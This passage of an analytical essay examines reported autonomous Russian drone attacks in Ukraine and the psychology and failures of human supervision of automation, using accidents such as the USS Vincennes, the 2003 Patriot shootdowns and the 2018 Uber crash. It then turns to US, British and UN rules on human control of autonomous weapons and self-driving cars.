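The test shows little about how well such drones work. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* cites Anthony King of the University of Exeter, who thinks human control is still more effective and more ethical. Ukraine's rules would have discouraged a second test even if the first had gone well, so the unit's not repeating it doesn't necessarily support his view. HuffPost Greece mentions reports from 2023 of Ukrainian drones finding and attacking vehicles without human help, so the attack at Bakhmut may not have been the first autonomous one in the war.

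### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The evidence is strongest for an attack on Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front, because investigators had wreckage to examine. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukraine's state news agency first reported two dead and nine injured, according to Outlook India.

Meduza lists what led Ukrainian investigators to conclude that software had chosen the target:

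- The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals.
- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that can run image-recognition software.
- The data on the module was not encrypted. It included images of the terrain, which could keep the drone on course, and code that experts said showed what kinds of object it had learned to attack.

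The code is the most important evidence. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that missing antennas alone don't prove that a drone chose its target, since it could have followed a preset route. The module alone doesn't prove it either, because the same computer could handle navigation or terminal guidance. Code that recognises propane tanks and steers towards them would be much harder to explain any other way.

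It is less clear which drone the code came from. Meduza reports that the unencrypted module was in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that investigators analysed modules from drones that had failed to explode, and the one that killed three people can't be among them. The newspaper's reporters saw two other drones, and its article did not show the wreckage of the fatal one. The evidence for that attack may therefore rest partly on its resemblance to others.

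The findings also come from one side in the war, and Russia has not publicly confirmed them. Nvidia confirmed that the module in the photographs was its product. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the modules the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. According to Rzeczpospolita, she said that if the findings held up, the attack would be the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians.

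Accounts also differ on what people had chosen before launch. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had directed the drone towards a specific location. Meduza reports that it was programmed to fly to a target such as a petrol station and then picked its final target there. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that people had programmed it to destroy the station's propane tanks. Glavcom's *Російський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом убив трьох цивільних у Запоріжжі* reports that operators only sent it towards an area, where it searched for tanks.

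The difference affects how we classify the weapon. If the operators picked out the tanks at one station, the software only had to find an object they had already chosen, much as a cruise missile finds a building. If they sent the weapon to a district to look for any propane tank, it selected its own target in the full sense. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but if they named the station, they selected more than a category.

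Most accounts agree that the drone missed. Rzeczpospolita reports that it dropped towards the station and hit the wall of the building next door, while Glavcom describes it clipping the wall of a residential building as it manoeuvred. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that it exploded near people sheltering. These accounts all draw on the same newspaper investigation, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

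On this evidence, the three people died because the drone flew into a wall, not because its software mistook them for a target. A human pilot could also have hit the wall. People had sent the explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, where it might well have killed civilians even if it had hit the tanks.

Meduza also reports that Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and that Ukraine was using Russian-occupied Crimea to test drones that select their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, was the source for the Ukrainian tests, and nobody had reported deaths from those tests.

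### Whether armies should use such weapons

Jamming is the most common argument for letting a drone select its own target, but it justifies this only in some cases. People can choose a fixed target, such as a bridge, before launch. They can choose a moving target if the link lasts until they have seen it, and terminal guidance can then steer the drone to it. An army needs the drone to select its own target only if the link fails before then and neither a cable-controlled drone nor another weapon would work. In that case, the alternative may be not to attack, and soldiers under fire from the target may die.

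The need for speed is a very strong reason to let a weapon fire without an operator's decision when a ship is under missile attack, but a weak one when a drone is searching for lorries. Saxon proposed that designers slow autonomous weapons down enough for people to apply judgement and law while the weapons operate. That would suit the drone, since a minute's delay may only mean losing one target, but it would make the ship's gun too slow to stop the missiles.

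Autonomous drones could also help an army such as Ukraine's, which is short of soldiers and losing drone crews. But the other side can use them too, and Mako warns of a "flash crash", in which automated forces react to one another faster than anyone can calm the situation.

Supporters also argue that machines could be more precise than frightened or tired soldiers. Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, set out this argument in a 2013 report that Rešlová excerpts. Supporters compare machines with the people who would otherwise decide, whose conduct is "not always a very high standard". The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would make military robots comply with the law of war. Heyns noted that if a machine complied better than people, there might even be a duty to use it.

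That is a reasonable standard, but the three attacks are not evidence that any weapon meets it. UNIDIR expects constant failures in places as complex as a battlefield, though this is also a prediction rather than a measurement. Precision might be easiest against objects such as radars at sea and hardest against people in a town, where a weapon would have to detect, among other things, whether someone is trying to surrender.

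Other objections would remain even if the machines were accurate. The Red Cross argues that they replace human decisions about life and death with sensors and software, which it finds especially troubling when the targets are people. Someone who sends a drone over a wide area for several hours makes a much vaguer judgement than a soldier who fires artillery at a wood. Neither considers each person individually, but the soldier, or a commander, has at least judged that this wood is worth attacking now.

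Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody chose the particular target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that criminal law looks for intent behind a specific attack, so a commander whose weapon unforeseeably kills someone will probably escape prosecution. Others say commanders are still responsible for whatever they deploy. The Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia attacks are easier cases, because people chose to send one group of drones to kill everything in an area and another drone to a petrol station. Responsibility would be harder to assign if users had carefully tested and limited a weapon and it still killed a civilian.

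Investigators may also lack the evidence to decide who was responsible. Mako notes that a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, and the uncertainty about Libya and Bakhmut supports this point. The modules from Zaporizhzhia show that a drone's onboard computer can preserve a record, but only if it survives the explosion and investigators can read it.

Such weapons could spread quickly because their parts are cheap. The Nvidia module costs a few hundred dollars, and students and start-ups use it for ordinary projects. Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia, but Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that buyers can get it through resale markets. UNIDIR predicted in 2021 that the first users of autonomous weapons would be those who were willing to accept unreliable ones and had little concern about harming bystanders.

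## What a human supervisor can do at each level

Governments often answer worries about autonomous weapons by promising to keep a person in or on the loop. This safeguard depends on that person noticing when the machine is wrong, working out what is happening and acting in time. Psychologists have tested in experiments whether people can do this, and several fatal accidents show how human supervision can fail.

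### How supervisors lose track

A technician who steers a bomb-disposal robot round a wire knows where the wire is. If the robot drives itself, the technician has to work out the scene from a screen, and may still be doing so when the robot gets stuck. This loss of situation awareness makes the technician slower and more prone to mistakes, which psychologists call the out-of-the-loop problem.

Attention also fades when nothing happens. An American general responsible for air-defence crews described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who has worked on air defence for more than 35 years, quotes the remark in *Patriot Wars* and thinks it unrealistic to expect people to stay vigilant while monitoring a machine for long periods.

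Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to two kinds of mistake. If software marks suspicious objects in a robot's video, a technician may overlook a bomb because the software didn't mark it, or treat a lunchbox as a bomb because the software did. These problems reinforce one another, since people who trust a machine check it less often and so know less about what it is doing.

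### What the experiments found

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice, to help them. After the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions, and how much control people had kept before the failure made a large difference.

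By 2013 at least 18 experiments had compared different degrees of automation, on tasks such as controlling drones and air traffic. The table shows how the results changed as automation increased, using a rank correlation from −1 (always lower with more automation) to +1 (always higher).

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
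| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation usually helped people while it worked but left them worse off when it failed. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the degree of automation had a correlation of −0.84 with both performance after the failure and situation awareness. These correlations measure how consistent the pattern was, but not how much slower or less accurate people became.

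The harm was greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. Across that step, the correlation for performance after a failure was −0.90. This is a good reason to leave the choice to a person where failures matter, but the figure seems to come from only two experiments.

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such results to predict performance in a complex workplace, where many parts interact in ways nobody foresees. Their objection is a good reason not to apply the exact correlations to a warship, but a weaker reason to ignore the general pattern, because accident investigators have found similar problems in trained crews.

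*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed results from earlier studies. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on. Some found that drivers' workload was at an unsuitable level, while others found it about the same as in manual driving.

In simulators, drivers usually get their hands on the wheel or a foot on the brake within a few seconds of a level 3 car's takeover request, though they take longer if they were busy with something else. They can do this before they understand why they need to take over, so measuring takeover time only up to the first movement overstates how ready drivers are.

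*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) tested an arrangement closer to a weapon. In its partly automated condition, a computer located and identified the target, and the pilot controlled firing. Participants responded faster to a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. The result supports giving supervisors an active task, although a supervisor who responds quickly may still not notice that the computer has picked the wrong target.

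There is much less evidence from real operators using AI in war. The Cipher Brief calls the debate about human control "overwhelmingly normative rather than empirical", and warns that tired analysts may "rubber-stamp" targets suggested by systems such as Ukraine's Avengers. An army could measure this by slipping known civilian vehicles into the suggestions during an exercise and counting how many the analysts approve.

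### Four accidents

| Accident | Arrangement on paper | Time available | What the supervisor believed | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | People identified the target and chose to fire (about level 2) | 220 seconds for the captain, under 60 at the end | A fighter was diving towards the ship | The crew misreported its altitude and nobody checked |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | The crew could approve or stop the launch (level 5 or 6) | About 60 seconds | A missile was coming | The software misclassified a friendly aircraft and the crew trusted it |
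| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | The battery fired unless someone stopped it (level 6) | No time before launch, once the launchers were ready | A missile was coming | An order to get ready caused a launch |
| Uber test car, 2018 | The car drove while an operator watched the road | 5.6 seconds from first detection, 0.2 from the alert | Nothing was wrong, until about the last second | The operator looked away and the software delayed its response |

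The levels for the three military cases are on the ten-step scale. The Uber operator had the same duty as a driver at level 2 on the scale for cars.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft but couldn't identify their type, so the crew had to. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes.

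While the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, the airliner took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. A sailor picked up an identification signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced that the airliner was an F-14. The signal probably came from a military plane still on the ground, because he had left his equipment set to the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away.

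When the airliner was 12 to 15 nautical miles from the ship, another sailor began reporting that it was descending. His own display would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they expect. The captain's air-defence adviser passed on the reports without checking the console in front of him, although he had served on the ship for five years.

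The captain, Will Rogers, first heard of the possible threat 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He was also directing the fight with the gunboats, and one of the ship's guns had jammed. The large screens he relied on couldn't show altitude as it changed. He declined a request to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. After reports began that it was descending, he had only 20 to 30 seconds to decide.

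The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data. So more human involvement isn't always safer. But a fully automatic Aegis might also have shot down the airliner, since the plane was flying towards the ship and not answering warnings.

The investigation cleared the crew of negligence and held Iran partly responsible. The American military was judging its own ship, which is a reason to treat those verdicts cautiously. The investigation's technical findings are more convincing because they contradict the crew's account.

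### The two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. According to Hawley, in semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) blames several failures:

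- The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were too broad for the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado didn't answer the battery's automatic request to identify itself, probably because of a power failure that its crew couldn't see.
- The battery lacked the codes for a second identification system.
- Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little idea what else was in the sky.

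The Patriot crew had about a minute, which would have been enough to phone someone who knew where the Tornado was. But their only link was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and they had been trained to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

The ministry writes that the crew launched the missile, while Hawley puts much of the blame on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Whichever mode the battery was in, the crew needed a reason to doubt the software but had almost no independent information to give them one.

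After this accident, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a launch. Hawley describes how this precaution failed. Radio interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The officer only wanted to prepare, but at least one battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher was ready. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the missile homed in on an American F/A-18, killing the pilot.

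Someone could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who hadn't done so. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had acted as the Army trained them to. To abort the missile, the officer would also have had to realise that the order had caused a launch.

Patriot performed well against enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Patriot stopped eight and probably the ninth, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of classification errors was likely to kill someone.

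The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley's account suggests that this would help little without better training, because an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He had described the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper, but the Army later shortened training and used less experienced crews. He has an interest in showing that he was right, although a member of the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened in that paper.

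### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras.

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't predict where she was going.

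Uber's self-driving system detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Engineers had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, and it did not alert the operator until that second had passed, 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down for about five seconds and looked up one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit a woman at 39 miles an hour.

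When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour. It needed about 21 metres to stop with the hardest braking the police thought possible, and without braking it would cover that distance in about 1.1 seconds. Even if the alert had sounded immediately, the operator would have had only about a tenth of a second to react to stop in time.

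About 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator had taken control three seconds after an alert. If an alert had sounded at first detection and she had responded as quickly, she would have had 2.6 seconds left, enough to stop. But the software didn't yet predict a collision, and an operator who heard alerts for everything beside the road would soon learn to ignore them. She therefore had to watch the road herself.

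She had looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little to address their complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

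Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because both companies considered the two systems incompatible. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the factory system on. The car avoided the woman in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the simulation suggests that a second automatic system would have been a better safeguard than a bored supervisor.

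### One supervisor for several robots

Supervising several robots leaves less time for each. A common formula estimates the largest number that one person can manage:

**number of robots = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1**

Suppose a robot can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. While it works alone, the supervisor has time to help five others, so one supervisor can handle at most 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 robots.

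The time for each intervention has to include finding out what the robot has been doing. If that adds a minute, the result is 10 ÷ 3 + 1, or about 4.3, so the supervisor can manage only four robots.

The formula works only if the robots need help one at a time. With six robots, the supervisor is always busy, and if all six need help at once, the last one waits 10 minutes. Suppose instead that the robots need help at random times, each for 2 minutes in every 12, or a sixth of the time. When one robot needs help, the chance that at least one of the other five needs it too is 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60 percent. Even with three robots, the chance is about 31 percent.

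By the formula, one of Waymo's remote assistants could cover 43 cars, their share of the fleet, only if each car drove for 42 minutes between requests that took one minute to answer. But requests often have a common cause, so they are more likely to overlap. For example, a power cut that switched off a district's traffic lights could make dozens of cars request help at once. The waiting taxis might block a street but would be unlikely to kill anyone.

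A supervisor's control over a weapon depends on what the weapon does when the supervisor doesn't answer. Suppose six loitering munitions find six vehicles at the same moment, and their operator needs 10 seconds to check each vehicle. If the munitions wait for approval, the operator can check all six vehicles in a minute, although some may escape. If each munition attacks after 10 seconds unless the operator stops it, the operator has time to check only one vehicle, and the other five munitions attack unchecked targets.

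### The case against relying on approval

People who make their own decisions also attack the wrong targets. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was approaching, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers.

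Ramos thinks software that pointed out contradictions might have helped, but he still wants a person to make the decision. He argues that machines calculate probabilities and can't judge intent, such as whether a child crouching by a road is playing or planting a bomb. His mistake doesn't show that a machine would have done worse.

He is more willing to accept autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, where he thinks targets are easier to tell apart. That is reasonable when the sky is empty, but the Vincennes and both Patriot batteries hit aircraft in airspace they shared with airliners or thousands of friendly flights.

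Speed is a stronger argument against requiring approval. Hawley, who criticised how the Army used Patriot's automatic mode, still thinks defending against many ballistic missiles at once requires a high level of automation. He warns that operators can also trust a machine too little and interfere when it needs to act quickly. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission.

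The hardest case is a fast threat in crowded airspace, where waiting for approval and firing without it are both dangerous. Commanders can make the operator's decision easier beforehand. The Defense Science Board recommended fixing the identification system, which had also performed badly in exercises, and giving returning aircraft safe corridors. The British inquiry called for classification rules that fitted the missiles Iraq was known to have. These measures leave an operator with fewer mistakes to catch in a minute.

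### What makes supervision real

A supervisor needs enough time to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. Designers should measure how long this takes by staging surprise failures late in a shift, because people who expect a test will watch for it. If one person will supervise several machines, designers should also test several alarms at once.

The supervisor also needs **information** from more than one source. Several members of the Vincennes crew believed that the airliner was descending, but it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently. Ramos had three reports that agreed but were wrong. A raw sensor reading or a call to another unit can be more useful than another person repeating the same mistake.

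**Authority** means that the supervisor may refuse or stop an action, and that colleagues take the supervisor's doubts seriously. One officer on the Vincennes suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, but nobody else questioned the identification. Patriot crews had formal power to stop a launch, but their commanders encouraged them to trust the system. An operator who expects to be punished for missing a real missile, but not for trusting the computer, has little reason to stop a launch.

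**Training** should include cases in which the machine is wrong. Hawley criticises the Army for teaching Patriot crews fixed drills, which prepared them badly for unfamiliar situations. After 2003 the Army added exercises based on the shootdowns and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

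Finally, the supervisor needs **a working way to stop the machine** and has to know what each command does. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers into ready status didn't realise that this would cause a launch. Stopping also has to leave the machine in a safe state, which is easier for a bomb-disposal robot than for a car at speed. If jamming cuts the link to a loitering munition, the operator can't stop it from the screen.

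From level 7 upwards on the ten-step scale, a supervisor can't stop an individual action. They can only set limits beforehand and decide afterwards whether to use the machine again.

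## The duties that come with a grade

A grade matters legally when a law or an order attaches duties to it. Senior officials may have to approve a weapon twice if it counts as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous. If a car counts as self-driving, the person behind the wheel may no longer be responsible for how it drives. Such rules require someone to approve, watch, stop or take responsibility for the machine, and they give its maker a reason to argue about the grade.

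### Which American weapons need senior approval

Under the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, the people who command or operate any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. CSIS, a Washington research institute, explains in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, although people often assume that a person must approve each attack. The paper predates the directive's 2023 revision, which kept the same approach.

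What the Pentagon requires instead is a senior review of certain weapons. Officials can find out whether a weapon needs one by asking five questions:

1. Will it attack only what an operator has selected?
2. Will it defend a base, ship or vehicle with people in it against very fast or very numerous attacks, firing only at objects, with an operator who can stop it?
3. Will it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again firing only at objects and with an operator who can stop it?
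4. Will it use only non-lethal force that works without impact or explosion, and only against objects?
5. Has a senior review already approved a version that isn't substantially different?

If the answer to any of these is yes, the weapon doesn't need a new senior review. A ship's missile-defence gun is exempt under the second question, but the navy would need approval for a gun that fired by itself at swimmers. A Talon robot with a remotely fired gun is exempt under the first. A weapon like the Harpy would need a review, because it selects radars by itself and isn't defending anything. The questions don't apply to a driverless supply lorry, because the directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles. The directive also excludes mines, cyber weapons and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

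The exemptions depend on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon, so commanders need approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in some other way. Officials are also supposed to record why a weapon is exempt before development and again before units receive it for real operations.

### What the reviewers check

Three officials have to agree at each review. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer, take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them before formal development, and the acquisition chief before fielding.

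Before development, they mostly examine designs and plans. They verify that:

- commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgement
- the weapon will finish its attack within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask the operator
- the design and the planned use take account of risks to people and objects that aren't targets
- the design makes failures and tampering unlikely and limits the damage they could do
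- engineers have planned realistic tests
- any AI will comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review

Before the officials allow the weapon to be fielded, testers must have tried it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to fool it, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. Operators need training and a display that shows what the weapon is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. There must also be a system for detecting changes in the surroundings or the data that could cause failures, and lawyers must have finished their full review.

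This list is demanding, but it contains no numbers, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum time for an operator to react. The Pentagon defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which leaves the reviewers to decide what is acceptable.

The exemptions are also less cautious than they look. A missile battery like the Patriots that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 would probably be exempt, because it defends people against fast attacks and an operator can stop it. It would still need ordinary testing and a legal review, but not a review by the three officials.

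A weapon that has passed review needs a new one if its software, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. For a drone that uses machine learning, somebody has to decide whether an update counts as substantial. A working group of Pentagon staff can advise, but only when a military service asks.

### Waivers and a coming rewrite

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that both the old and new versions of the policy allow this. A Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet in 2019, seven years after the first directive, that no weapon had been required to undergo the review. In early 2023 it was still unclear whether any had.

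Breaking Defense saw two possible explanations: either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or officials had waived it. The first is less troubling, although it could also mean that developers were designing weapons to fit the exemptions. Human Rights Watch calls the waiver a loophole. A waiver for emergencies is defensible, since a review that takes months may be useless to soldiers under attack. But outsiders can't tell how often the Pentagon uses it, and publishing a yearly count would reveal very little sensitive information.

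President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, which ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, could change more than any waiver. Department policy, not statute, requires the review, so officials can narrow or drop it without a vote in Congress. The bill that would put the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon into law would limit their freedom to change that definition, but the definition alone would not require a review.

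### Human confirmation in Ukraine and Britain

Ukraine reportedly has a simpler rule, which requires a person to confirm the target before a strike. The rule keeps attacks at level 5 or below on the ten-step scale. Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker behind the Bakhmut test, wants the government to relax it.

The rule evidently has exceptions, because the Octopus interceptor attacks incoming drones without approval for each one. That exception resembles the American one for defence against objects. It is unclear how late the confirmation has to come, and whether marking a target before the link fails is enough.

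In Britain the argument is about whether a person must choose each target. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI calls for human involvement appropriate to the context, and allows this to mean setting a weapon's limits beforehand rather than supervising it in real time. A commander could therefore choose the search area and the target profile while the weapon chose the targets. A government might be able to stop requiring a person to choose each target without changing the policy's wording, but it would have to show that the limits were tight enough to replace that choice.

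### What states agreed about human control

Campaigners use a different phrase, "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still calls the need for it urgent. Supporters define it in several ways, but they generally want someone to understand the weapon and the target area well enough to foresee what will happen, and to be able to limit or stop the attack. If the law required this control, an attack without it would be unlawful even if the weapon hit a legitimate target.

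Governments at the UN talks moved away from the phrase. The December draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

The report that the expert group adopted on 4 September 2026 requires "control and human judgment", as speakers quoted it in an automatic United Nations transcript. The word order may matter, because a lawyer could argue that "human" describes only the judgement and not the control. Human Rights Watch welcomed this part of the report but paraphrases it as "human control and judgment", which removes the ambiguity.

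The chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report a week later. According to another United Nations transcript, he said it also specifies how people exercise control and judgement, sets out measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and deals with responsibility and accountability. People must be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye put a narrow reading of it on the record. In its view, the references to control and judgement create no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and don't require constant direct control. It also understands the text to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person authorised beforehand. On that reading, an officer who launches a Harpy towards a well-chosen area of sea may have exercised enough control, even though nobody approves the specific radar it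 hits.

Human Rights Watch lists the cuts to the text and blames states including Russia and the United States for them. The final version no longer refers to ethics or to the design and development of weapons, and it covers only the law of war instead of all international law. It also omits the draft's requirements on predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The International Committee of the Red Cross had defended those requirements in a working paper (ICRC, 2026) as a way to put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

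Losing "predictability" may matter less than it seems, because nobody can say what effects to expect from an unpredictable weapon. "Traceability" is harder to replace, because without records from the weapon, investigators may be unable to tell whether a person exercised any judgement.

The chair had himself removed another paragraph from the December draft. Under it, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but had to destroy them afterwards. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before the report's adoption, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. He feared "should" would weaken obligations that states already had,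 so he left the matter for future negotiations.

### Two more years of talks

On 21 November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group must also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. The conference president told reporters that the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate. According to Yeni Şafak, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop".

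The mandate is therefore several steps from a treaty. By 2028 the group has to agree on a text by consensus, so any one government can block it. The states would then have to adopt the text as a protocol, also by consensus. Under the convention, a protocol takes effect only after 20 states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it.

Support for binding rules is broad. By September, 76 states, including 70 of the convention's 128 members, wanted to start negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed a negotiating mandate before the November conference. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* puts support at the conference at about 100 countries. In October, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Austria argued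 in September that another mandate just to discuss the subject would settle nothing, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way.

Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It told the September meeting that the law of war already applies in full, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that human control is important but each state should decide what form it takes. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, describes Russia as leading the opposition in November and stalling from the first day.

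**The United States** also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters, and sought flexibility on human judgement. But diplomats quoted by the Guardian thought the American delegates, unlike the Russians, were looking for a compromise. The delegation told the conference that Presidents Trump and Xi had just discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, which suggests that Washington objects less to human control than to a treaty defining it.

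The Red Cross wants two rules that the September text lacks. In its summary of proposals for the meeting (ICRC, 2026), it recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing the rest to target only objects that are military by nature. The Red Cross regretted that the November outcome was a missed opportunity.

Several other governments' positions are less clear. Antena 3 lists France and Germany among the opponents of a new binding law, but Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that both had earlier declared the draft rules ready for negotiation. Britain didn't join that declaration, although it prefers this forum to any other.

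States that lose patience could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for cluster munitions in 2008. This would avoid the veto, but the countries with the most advanced weapons probably wouldn't join. Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and both sides in Ukraine have used those weapons. A treaty without the main military powers could still influence what other countries buy, but it would not bind the armies now testing autonomous drones.

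### When the driver stops being responsible

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts responsibility very near the boundary between levels 2 and 3, though it doesn't use the level numbers. A car travels autonomously under the Act if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or the road in order to intervene immediately. The government must also authorise the car as self-driving, which requires it to drive safely and legally.

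If a level 2 car hits a ladder that a lorry has dropped on the motorway, the police could prosecute the driver for careless driving. If an authorised car hits it with the self-driving feature on, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. The company that obtained the authorisation is accountable to the regulator. If the car had asked the person to take over and the time allowed had run out, they would be responsible again as the driver. They remain responsible throughout for matters such as insurance.

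Under an Act of 2018, the insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself, so an injured cyclist doesn't have to prove a software error before being paid. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

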